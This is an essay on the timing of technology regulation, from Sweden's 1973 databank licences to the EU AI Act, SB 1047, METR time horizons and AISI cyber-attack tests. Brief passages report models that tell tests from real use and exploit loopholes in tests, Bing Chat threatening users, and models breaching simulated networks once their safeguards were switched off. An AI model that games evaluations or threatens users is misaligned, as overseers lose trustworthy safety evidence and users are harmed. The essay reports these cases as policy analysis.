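| | Software security | Driverless cars | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held most of the data | Software makers and the organisations that attackers had targeted | Operators and manufacturers, with separate records held by police and insurers | Vendors and the police or businesses using the systems |
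| Who had to report | Organisations that lost personal data, under state laws; makers of products sold in Europe since September 2026 | Companies testing in California from 2014; companies nationwide from 2021 | Almost nobody at federal level |
| What outsiders could learn | Many thefts of data, but often not the flaw responsible | Crashes, and injury rates for companies that also published mileage | Accuracy in tests, but rarely errors in use |
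| Who could act on it quickly | No American regulator for most software | State permit offices and NHTSA | Cities and states; in Illinois, also individuals |

Companies that must report to a regulator do not always have to inform the public. Under Europe's new rules, they report exploited software flaws to the authorities first, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Crash reports carry much less of this risk, so NHTSA can publish most of them, although companies may ask it to withhold details as trade secrets. A public register of software flaws would have to delay some entries until a repair was available.

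Facial recognition had the weakest record of use because, as with the databanks of the 1970s, the person harmed may not know that a computer was involved. Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in January 2020, found out only when detectives showed him the photographs and one remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. The 2024 settlement of his lawsuit bars Detroit police from arresting anyone on a facial recognition result alone. It also made them review their earlier cases for errors, which no federal rule had required.

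## What happened where governments acted early

Illinois passed its biometric law before companies had found most uses for the technology, and later had to fix only the penalties. Critics of early regulation expect most such laws to turn out worse. The legal scholar Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that people respond to a new technology with wonder, then fear, then legislation. In this view, early statutes can lock in immature designs, discourage experiments and protect companies already in the market, so governments should rely mostly on general law about fraud, contracts and injury.

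This is also a testable forecast. Waiting looks better if early rules usually fitted the technology badly and governments could not get rid of them.

### Sweden's licences for databanks

Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973. The historian Ilshammar traces it to a public debate about computers that peaked with the 1970 census. From July 1973, anyone who wanted to keep personal data on a computer had to get a licence from the new Data Inspection Board. The act had few general rules on handling data, and the board judged case by case whether a file would intrude unduly on people's privacy and set conditions for it.

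The legislators misjudged how ordinary computer files would become. By early 1979 the board had received about 20,000 applications and dealt with 18,000, according to *User Needs and Confidentiality in Sweden* (von Brunken, 1979). It handled 65 percent by a simplified procedure, so nearly 12,000 files had not needed the close examination central to the law. The other 6,000 or so, which included most research files, often took a lot of work, and the board charged for it by the hour. Carl-Gunnar Janson, the dean of social sciences at Stockholm University, said the law was already harming research and proposed that purely scientific files should need no licence. Researchers were an interested party, and von Brunken observed that people worried less about the law the further they were from research.

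A government commission began reviewing the act in 1976. The first amendments, in 1979, mainly set out what the board should consider, and a larger simplification followed in 1982. Under the version in the Data Inspection Board of Sweden's *The Data Act 1973* (1996), everyone who kept a file still needed a general licence, but only certain files needed separate permission, such as those on health or political views, or on people with no connection to the organisation. A shop could now list its customers without separate permission. Sweden replaced the act in 1998 to comply with a European directive. By then people had considered it outdated for many years, according to Mondaq's *Data Protection Laws of the World Handbook*.

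In return for this trouble, Swedes could ask once a year, free of charge, what information a computer file held about them. Britain legislated for a similar right about a decade later. The Swedish board also learned how many files there were and which kinds caused difficulty, while Britain, which had waited, still had to guess how many systems there were in 1984.

### Utah's digital signatures

Utah's legislators wanted to make electronic documents legally binding. Their Digital Signature Act of 1995, the first of its kind, relied on one technique, in which a person signs a document with a private key and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Certification authorities, which the state would license, were to confirm whose key it was.

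In *Misplaced Priorities*, Biddle criticised how the act allocated liability. A certification authority could limit its liability for a wrong certificate, but a person who was careless with a private key might be liable for whatever a thief signed with it. Federal law already limited a cardholder's loss from a stolen credit card to $50, so shoppers had little reason to switch to digital signatures.

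Utah's mistake was to expect ordinary people to obtain their own certificates from licensed companies. Online shops instead accepted card numbers and clicks on a button, and tolerated some fraud. In 2000 Congress gave legal force to almost any electronic sound or symbol that a person meant as a signature. An executive of Digital Signatures Trust, a company founded after Utah passed its law, told BizWest (2000) that a signature "can be pressing the number nine on my phone." The mathematics behind the certificates was sound, and browsers use the same kind of keys to check that a website is genuine.

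Utah abandoned its digital signature law in steps. The Utah Legislature's *An Act Relating to Digital Signatures* (2000) ended a requirement that a state agency act as a certification authority. Phil Windley, a former chief information officer of Utah, wrote in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (2005) that the law was "not being used". He still liked its aim and suggested issuing a digital signature with every driving licence. The repeal took effect in May 2006, according to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*, and the Legislature appropriated no money for it.

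Repealing the act caused little disruption because hardly anyone depended on it. But Government Technology's *Digital Signature Law Inked* had called the act a model that states across the country were following, and Washington state and Malaysia had already adopted similar systems. Each of those governments then had its own law to maintain or repeal.

### The Communications Decency Act

In February 1996 Congress made it a crime to send "indecent" material to anyone under 18 over the internet, or to display "patently offensive" material where a minor could see it. Offenders faced up to two years in prison. Website operators had a legal defense if they checked visitors' ages, for example by asking for a credit card.

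Congress had borrowed the idea of indecency from broadcasting, where a few stations reach everyone with a receiver. Online, anyone could publish, and most people who did could not afford to check readers' ages. A library or a health charity would have had to remove material that was lawful for adults or risk prosecution. In June 1997, the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* as violations of free speech. It noted that Congress had made no detailed findings on the problem and had held no hearings on these provisions. Section 230, part of the same act, survived.

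Judges blocked enforcement within four months of the law's passage, so correcting it took little more than a lawsuit. But that speed depended on a constitutional right. Swedish researchers who disliked the licensing system, or companies that found Utah's liability rules unfair, had no comparable way to stop a law that merely worked badly.

The court had relied partly on what technology could do in 1996. In June 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on commercial websites with a large share of sexual material. That law was narrower than the 1996 one, and the majority also stressed how much the internet had changed. Age-check laws still burden small publishers. Dickinson reports that Bluesky, a small social network, stopped operating in Mississippi over a state age-check law, and that its rival Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply with such laws.

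### Measured effects of the General Data Protection Regulation

The evidence on what the three older laws cost is mostly anecdotal, but economists have measured the costs of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive and applied to an industry already built around collecting data, so it was not an early rule. Still, its critics often cite it as a warning about regulating technology, and the measurements are the best available on what a strict computing rule costs.

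The largest estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), in which Janssen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that about a third of the available apps left the store because of the GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Most apps attract few users, but developers cannot tell in advance which will succeed, so fewer new apps should mean fewer successful ones. Using an economic model, they estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run.

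Developers everywhere sell to Europeans, so this study had no unaffected apps to use as a comparison group. Google also tightened its own requirements for apps in 2018, so it is harder to tell how much of the change the law caused. The estimated loss to consumers comes from a model of what people gain by using apps, and it leaves out the value of their privacy.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in young European technology companies with investment in American ones before and after the law took effect. The number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised in a deal fell by 39.6 percent. The results cover only the first few months, when investors may have been holding back until they understood the rules. If some of them moved their money from Europe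 to America, the comparison would also exaggerate the loss, because each such deal would lower the European figure and raise the American one.

The GDPR reduced tracking at first. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg examined more than 27,000 leading websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration*. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 percent and Google and Facebook gained market share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, though an effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators had watched most closely.

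Aridor, Che and Salz studied data from a company that serves online travel sites and found a more lasting kind of protection. The number of consumers the company could observe fell by about 12.5 percent, which suggests that many people used their new right to refuse tracking. The company could follow the remaining consumers for longer, and they became more valuable to advertisers. One explanation is that people who used to delete their cookies, and so appeared in the data as several different people, now opted out.

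None of these studies estimated the value of the benefits, such as data thefts avoided because companies never collected the data. They also cannot show how much of the cost arose because the rules were strict and how much because they came late. Some developers had built their apps around collecting personal data and had to rebuild or abandon them. Westin predicted this kind of expense in 1974 and gave it as a reason to legislate sooner. The results support Dickinson's concern about incumbents more than they support the claim that governments should wait longer.

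### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses and imposed duties, including risk management and human oversight, on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. Most other uses faced few or no new duties. But a model that can write poems, sort job applications and produce computer code has no single intended purpose. The draft placed most duties on whoever sold a system for a high-risk use, and barely covered the company that had built the underlying model.

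The European Parliament and member states added rules for general-purpose models before the AI Act became law in 2024. Developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test for serious risks and report incidents, among other duties. The act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold soon looked doubtful, because DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, rivalled leading American models with roughly a third of that amount, by outside estimates. But the Commission can change the threshold, or apply the stricter duties to a model below it, without a new law.

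Both sides of the argument about waiting can cite this episode. If the EU had adopted the 2021 draft within a year, its new law would not have properly addressed the most important AI products. But Europe could respond quickly to chatbots because a bill was already before Parliament.

Putting the act into practice has been slower. A code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply was due in May 2025 and came out in July, weeks before their duties began. The main rules for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready and many countries had not appointed the authorities to enforce the act. Large European companies had earlier asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission presented the postponement as part of a wider effort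 to cut the cost of digital regulation.

The Commission proposed that the rules start a fixed time after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In 2026 Parliament and the member states made those latest dates the fixed start dates and dropped the link to standards.

AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) had cited Europe's hesitation as a sign that governments might be rushing to regulate before they knew how to do it well. It also pointed to Jared Polis, the Colorado governor who signed the first comprehensive state AI law and then backed a federal pause on such laws. The delays show that the EU set deadlines its own institutions could not meet. They are little help in judging whether the high-risk rules are too strict, because those rules were not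 yet in operation and the Commission did not justify the postponement with evidence that the uses were safer than it had thought.

### A review of alleged false alarms

The computing cases are few, and people remember them partly because they went wrong. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner looked for a larger set in health and environmental policy. They searched critics' writings, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation.

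Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more), that the activity did not pose it. They checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies, then by national agencies, and used journal articles if neither had reviewed it.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
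|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, a long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned in force. The vaccinations did the most harm. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December 1976 officials had received 107 reports, including six deaths, of a rare nerve disease that was more common among vaccinated people. The government later paid $83 million in compensation.

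The review shows that critics' lists of needless regulation were unreliable. But the 88 cases are complaints rather than a sample of rules, so four in 88 is not an error rate for regulation. The four would also become 36 if authorities had regulated all 32 uncertain cases and every one proved harmless. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Their definition leaves out rules that cost far too much to reduce a real but small risk, which is a common complaint about regulation. The review's publisher, the European Environment Agency, favours precaution, and only five of the 34 case studies in its two volumes on early warnings (2001 and 2013) describe precautionary action.

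The finding is hard to apply to computing. The only cases on the list that involve computers or phones are about whether mobile phones and computer screens harm the body, a question that laboratory tests and medical statistics can help to settle. The early computing laws failed in another way, as governments had mostly identified a real problem or opportunity and then chosen an unsuitable rule. Children could find pornography online in 1996, organisations could misuse databanks in 1973, and Utah's law was mainly meant to promote electronic commerce. A review using this definition would therefore not count any of the three laws as a false alarm.

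### How hard the early rules were to undo

| Rule | Adopted | Correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's Data Act | 1973 | Simplified in 1982, replaced in 1998 | 9 and 25 years |
| Utah's Digital Signature Act | 1995 | Repealed in 2006 | 11 years |
| Indecency provisions | February 1996 | Blocked in June 1996, struck down in June 1997 | 4 and 16 months |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | 2024 | Main duties postponed in 2026 | About 2 years |

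Unregulated practices have mostly lasted longer than early laws. Engineers tried to stop third-party cookies in 1997, and the most widely used browser still accepts them. Software makers were disclaiming responsibility for faulty products in 1991, and no general American law stops them today. A legislature can repeal a statute with one vote, but many companies will defend an established practice that earns them income. Hardly anyone had a stake in keeping Utah's law, but the ban on internet taxes, which restrained governments rather than companies, had powerful beneficiaries and became permanent.

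Hansen and Tickner suggest that people can catch over-regulation quickly. They did so within one winter with swine flu, but Congress did not remove the warning label from saccharin until 2000, 23 years after requiring it. A faulty design can also last longer than the law that introduced it. Sweden's idea that computer users should report to an authority reappeared in Britain's register and then in the EU's 1995 directive, which generally required organisations to notify regulators when they processed personal data. The EU dropped that duty only with the GDPR, after concluding that it created paperwork without always improving protection.

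Repealing a law also doesn't recover the work it prevented, such as an app that nobody wrote or a study that a Swedish sociologist abandoned. And the comparison may make early rules look better than they were, since a bad law that stays in force is less likely to become a well-known mistake. Even so, the computing cases resemble the repealable rule in the two-period example more than the permanent one. But the example assumed that a government would drop a needless rule as soon as it learned the rule was needless, whereas Sweden and Utah took about a decade to make their main corrections.

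## The dispute over how much evidence frontier AI rules need

Unlike Sweden's databank law, which covered files that organisations already kept, SB 1047 aimed to prevent harms that no AI model had yet caused. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill in September 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, and take reasonable steps to prevent such harm. They would also have needed the ability to shut down any covered model still in their possession. The state attorney general could have sued a developer after a harm occurred or when public safety was in imminent danger.

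### The case against SB 1047

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, raised the scientific objections in a letter to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She objected that the bill relied on testing guidance that did not yet exist, and that no standardised test could confirm that a model could cause the harms the bill listed. She also saw little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation.

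A week later, eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They expected "very little public safety benefit" from it, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) suggested controlling the physical tools a weapon-maker needs, which would help no matter what software the person used. They also pointed out that people in California could still download a model released in another state.

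In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill singled out expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used for risky purposes. He wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

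Three months later, DeepSeek's V3 gave the point about size some support and also cast doubt on Europe's computing threshold. But if a threshold misses dangerous models, that is as much a reason to write a broader law as to have none. Wiener complained in a California State Senate press release that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Newsom turned to a group of researchers and industry leaders to produce the missing knowledge, and promised to work with legislators again in their next session. The group included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the bill. Newsom did not say what finding would persuade him to sign a bill, though California passed a different law in 2025.

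In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that the largest developers had already promised governments they would run such tests. If legislators waited for standards to become completely clear, he wrote, "the result will be to never enact any legislation at all". The long wait for an agreed standard in software liability supports his argument.

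The lack of casualties was also weaker evidence than Lofgren suggested. Wiener's office said the bill would cover models substantially more powerful than any that existed. Nobody could have observed harm from those models, whether or not they would be dangerous.

### Marginal risk

Opponents of early rules often ask for evidence of marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond that of existing tools. If a search engine gives the same dangerous instructions as a chatbot, restricting the chatbot achieves little. *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) argued that governments should keep to their existing rules for computing until they understand the marginal risk of AI. Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in how AI is regulated.

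He cited two false alarms. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 language model too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. People had also warned that AI-generated fakes would distort the 2024 presidential election, and he had seen no meaningful example of this. These cases are reasons to distrust confident predictions about the next model, but they don't show that a much stronger model would be safe.

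Casado's standard is also stricter than it first appears, because he defines marginal risk as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. If AI made an existing kind of fraud ten times as common, it would add a great deal of risk without creating a new class. The choice of baseline matters too. If each new model adds 10 percent to some danger, a regulator who compares each model only with the one before will see a small change every time, even though ten models will have raised the danger to about 2.6 times its original level.

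Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, avoided both problems by asking what AI adds to risk compared with earlier technologies such as search engines. They wanted strong evidence before governments adopted "highly committal policy", and thought a law passed without it might do more harm than good. But they also proposed work to obtain that evidence:

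- Researchers would list the ways AI could cause harm and measure the marginal risk of each.
- They would also list the possible policies, then draw up a blueprint that matched particular findings to responses.
- An early warning system would combine laboratory tests with reports of harm from real use.

This is a more complete wait-and-learn position than Casado's because it specifies the research and tries to connect it to decisions. It does not set deadlines or identify which results would justify a binding law.

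### Probabilities of catastrophe

Supporters of strict rules sometimes cite estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that governments should give these numbers no weight. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of earlier accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics. There are no comparable past events and no tested theory for human extinction caused by AI, so forecasters can only guess.

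Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among skilled forecasters, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't do much to show that their estimates of unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that they never give any event less than a 1 percent chance. By one common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster.

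They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, and recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Their case against using precise probabilities is strong. But they also say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, and a reader of the essay objected that the same uncertainty should apply to that claim. A government that waits is also relying on a rough estimate of the probability of harm, since the best choice in the two-period example depended on it.

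### Skewed evidence

Casper and colleagues made the fullest case against waiting for evidence, arguing that the evidence governments are waiting for will be skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, though such a report could have helped other developers avoid the same problem.

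Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. They can quickly check whether a model makes openly racist statements, but subtler bias can remain after a developer has trained the model not to make them. Rare disasters are even harder to study, because a system can work well many times before it fails. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986.

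These problems make marginal risk harder to measure. Researchers need to test the strongest models and find out how people use them, but companies control access to the models and the usage data. A government that demands such measurements without requiring disclosure lets companies decide how much evidence it will see.

Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that weak science can justify delaying a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 goals that would produce evidence, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully met nine of these goals as of February 2025, while the United States and Britain had each met only one, by setting up a government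 institute to study AI.

Some advocates of registration call the potential harm from registering too many models "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI. Sweden's experience with databank licences, also a process rule, suggests more caution, because routine applications swamped the regulator. But registration should be easier to manage for frontier AI, because only a few companies build the most capable models.

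### The comparison with tobacco and climate

Casper and colleagues support their comparison with the tobacco and fossil fuel debates by printing three statements without names and inviting readers to guess the sources. One is from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and one from the congressional letter to Newsom. The resemblance is striking, but it is weak evidence of motive, because someone with honest doubts and someone with a product to protect would both ask for more evidence.

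What the speakers knew and did is better evidence. Tobacco companies backed calls for more studies of a danger they had already confirmed. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the public that their models might help people make weapons. The evidence of danger was also much stronger for tobacco in 1965, when researchers could study decades of illness and death, than for AI catastrophes in 2024.

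The members of Congress don't fit the tobacco pattern well either. Lofgren and Eshoo supported the bill's public reporting requirements and whistleblower protections, which someone trying to hide evidence would probably resist. In her earlier letter, Lofgren used almost the same words that Casper and colleagues quote, but she was writing about openly released models. She cited a federal review that recommended monitoring those models instead of restricting them.

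The comparison fits parts of the industry better. NetChoice, a technology trade group, called the harms "entirely theoretical" in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), but also argued that the law should punish people who misuse AI rather than those who develop it. That second objection would remain even if the harms were proven. Wiener wrote that some companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed California bills on problems such as deepfakes and discrimination, where evidence of harm already existed. He was defending his own bill and did not name the companies, but if he was right, lack of evidence was not their main objection.

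Casper and colleagues also criticised the 17 researchers who had asked for strong evidence, because five of them had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The complaint was fair, but it did not show that the researchers' argument was wrong. Casper and colleagues did not claim that everyone who asks for evidence is acting in bad faith.

### Where the camps meet

In July 2025, all 17 of those researchers and three others asked governments to help produce the evidence, this time listing many of their outside interests. They wanted governments to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, including to the public, and to give legal protection to outside researchers who test models in good faith. These proposals brought them close to Casper and colleagues on process rules. They also acknowledged that people had used calls for evidence to justify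 inaction.

The two groups had also worked together on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writers included Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Kapoor. In it, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. The report makes no policy recommendations, so working on it did not commit anyone to a particular rule. Collecting the evidence once a year proved too slow, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had started publishing updates between editions.

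The two-period example roughly shows what an evidence-seeking rule might be worth. Suppose the rule prevents no harm itself, but brings evidence early enough to raise the chance of timely action from 50 to 70 percent. If the technology has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, the rule is worth 3, while full regulation costs 10 a period. At a 10 percent chance, the rule is worth 1. A low-cost rule can therefore make sense to people who disagree widely about the danger. If the chance of catastrophe is close to zero, the rule has to help with something else, such as detecting fraud, to meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard.

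### How a trigger works and how it fails

Even good evidence may not lead to action unless someone has agreed how to respond to it. Unlike the White House's 2016 milestones for AI, a trigger specifies the response in advance. A developer might promise to test each new model before release to see whether it could give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. If the tests could not rule this out, the developer would have to add safeguards before releasing the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out this risk.

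The companies did not have proof that their models could provide such help, and the trigger did not require that anyone be hurt first. Because a trigger like this applies when a model's safety is uncertain, the developer must show that the model is safe. Such a trigger also lets people who disagree about the future agree on a plan. Someone who expects the dangerous capability never to appear loses little by accepting the response, apart from the cost of testing and the risk of false alarms.

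A weak test can defeat the whole arrangement. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and more often exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous model might pass. A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that answers written biology questions well may be of little use to a novice in a laboratory.

The response can also fail, because a company that fears losing customers to a rival can raise its threshold or release the model anyway. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of these commitments were voluntary. If a test catches a dangerous model 80 percent of the time, and the company then keeps its promise 80 percent of the time, both steps work only 64 percent of the time.

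SB 1047 would have addressed Wiener's concern by making AI companies' safety promises enforceable. It could not have resolved Lofgren's concern that tests for catastrophic risk were unreliable, because there is no set of past catastrophes to check those tests against. Virginia had an easier task when it required police facial recognition software to pass a NIST accuracy test, because NIST could check the software's answers against photographs of people whose identities it already knew.

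### What would count as enough evidence

Each side asks for different evidence partly because it has a different kind of rule in mind.

| Who | Which rules | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lofgren | Duties and liability based on catastrophic risk | Reliable standard tests and data on real risks, preferably leading to a federal law |
| Casado | New rules specific to AI | Thorough research showing a new class of risk that existing policy cannot handle |
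| Narayanan and Kapoor | Restrictions on developing AI | A risk estimate that rests on comparable past events or sound theory |
| Bommasani and colleagues, 2024 | Highly committal policy | Strong evidence of marginal risk, from tests as well as actual harm |
| Wiener | Required testing and reasonable precautions | Warnings from experts and from developers themselves |
| Casper and colleagues | Process rules | No proof of a particular harm, since the rules exist to find out |

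Much of the disagreement is about whether evidence has to include harm that has already happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani and colleagues, says it does not, and also counts modelling, simulations and attempts to break a system's defences. NASA's standard for crew safety already relies on engineering analysis of this kind. Such analysis is less certain for AI, because no one understands large language models as well as engineers understand rockets.

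Evidence of what AI can do has already changed some minds without a catastrophe. According to the Civitas Institute, the White House had pushed for rapid adoption of AI, but in 2026 it began considering a review of models before their release, after signs that highly capable AI could threaten critical computer systems.

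## What has been learned about frontier AI since 2023, and what governments did

By the time the White House began considering a review of models before release, Britain had spent three years waiting for a better understanding of frontier AI. Its March 2023 white paper, *A Pro-innovation Approach to AI Regulation*, asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles to AI. Ministers put off new legislation because they thought rigid requirements "could hold back AI innovation". In February 2024, responding to comments on the paper, they wrote that every country would eventually have to legislate "once understanding of risk has matured".

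### The promises in Britain and California

Ministers also said that before legislating they would have to find existing safeguards inadequate, doubt that companies would carry out voluntary measures, and identify a targeted rule that would not unduly hold back innovation. These conditions were more specific than the FTC's 1998 advice on online privacy. But they were not a trigger for legislation, because no measurement could show that any of them had been met and ministers set no date.

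In November 2023 Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, to learn about the most capable models by testing them. This was an improvement on the 1970s, when the government never created the standing body that the Younger Committee wanted for databanks. But the institute started with no legal power to demand access to a model and has depended on companies' cooperation.

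In California, Newsom turned to an expert group after his 2024 veto. The group had to report in less than a year for its advice to shape a bill in the next legislative session.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

The most widely cited evidence on where capabilities are heading comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

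The trend is more reliable than the individual figures, because most of the human times for long tasks are estimates. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis that allowed for this uncertainty, found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent (ErnestScribbler, 2026). However, a consistent error in the human times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

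The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to compare how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

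The long horizons apply to tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success, works best where a computer can check the result. METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none good enough to use, although the best model did better than any had a year earlier.

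Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. The investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

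The longer horizons are the better guide to computer attacks, because an attacker can easily tell whether a break-in has worked. The data from companies' own staff are more relevant to forecasts of how soon AI will replace office workers.

### Tests of cyber attacks

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI concluded that the model could exploit poorly secured systems. The institute planned further tests against better defended ones.

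The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much better security and no planted way in. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports how three OpenAI models performed on it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
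| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The models had some advantages that a real attacker might lack. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not describe the versions available to the public. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons not to predict how often a real attack would succeed, but they do little to explain why two models solved the network every time when an older one never did.

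OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra as reaching its own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and AISI said its results supported that rating. OpenAI released the model with safeguards. The threshold therefore triggered action without requiring anyone to be hurt first, but preventing harm now depends on those safeguards.

Evidence from real attacks came later. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber attacks and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." As of 3 November, experts had still not seen a matching rise in attacks, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise thus began roughly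 three months after the warning, and the NCSC reported it two to three months after that.

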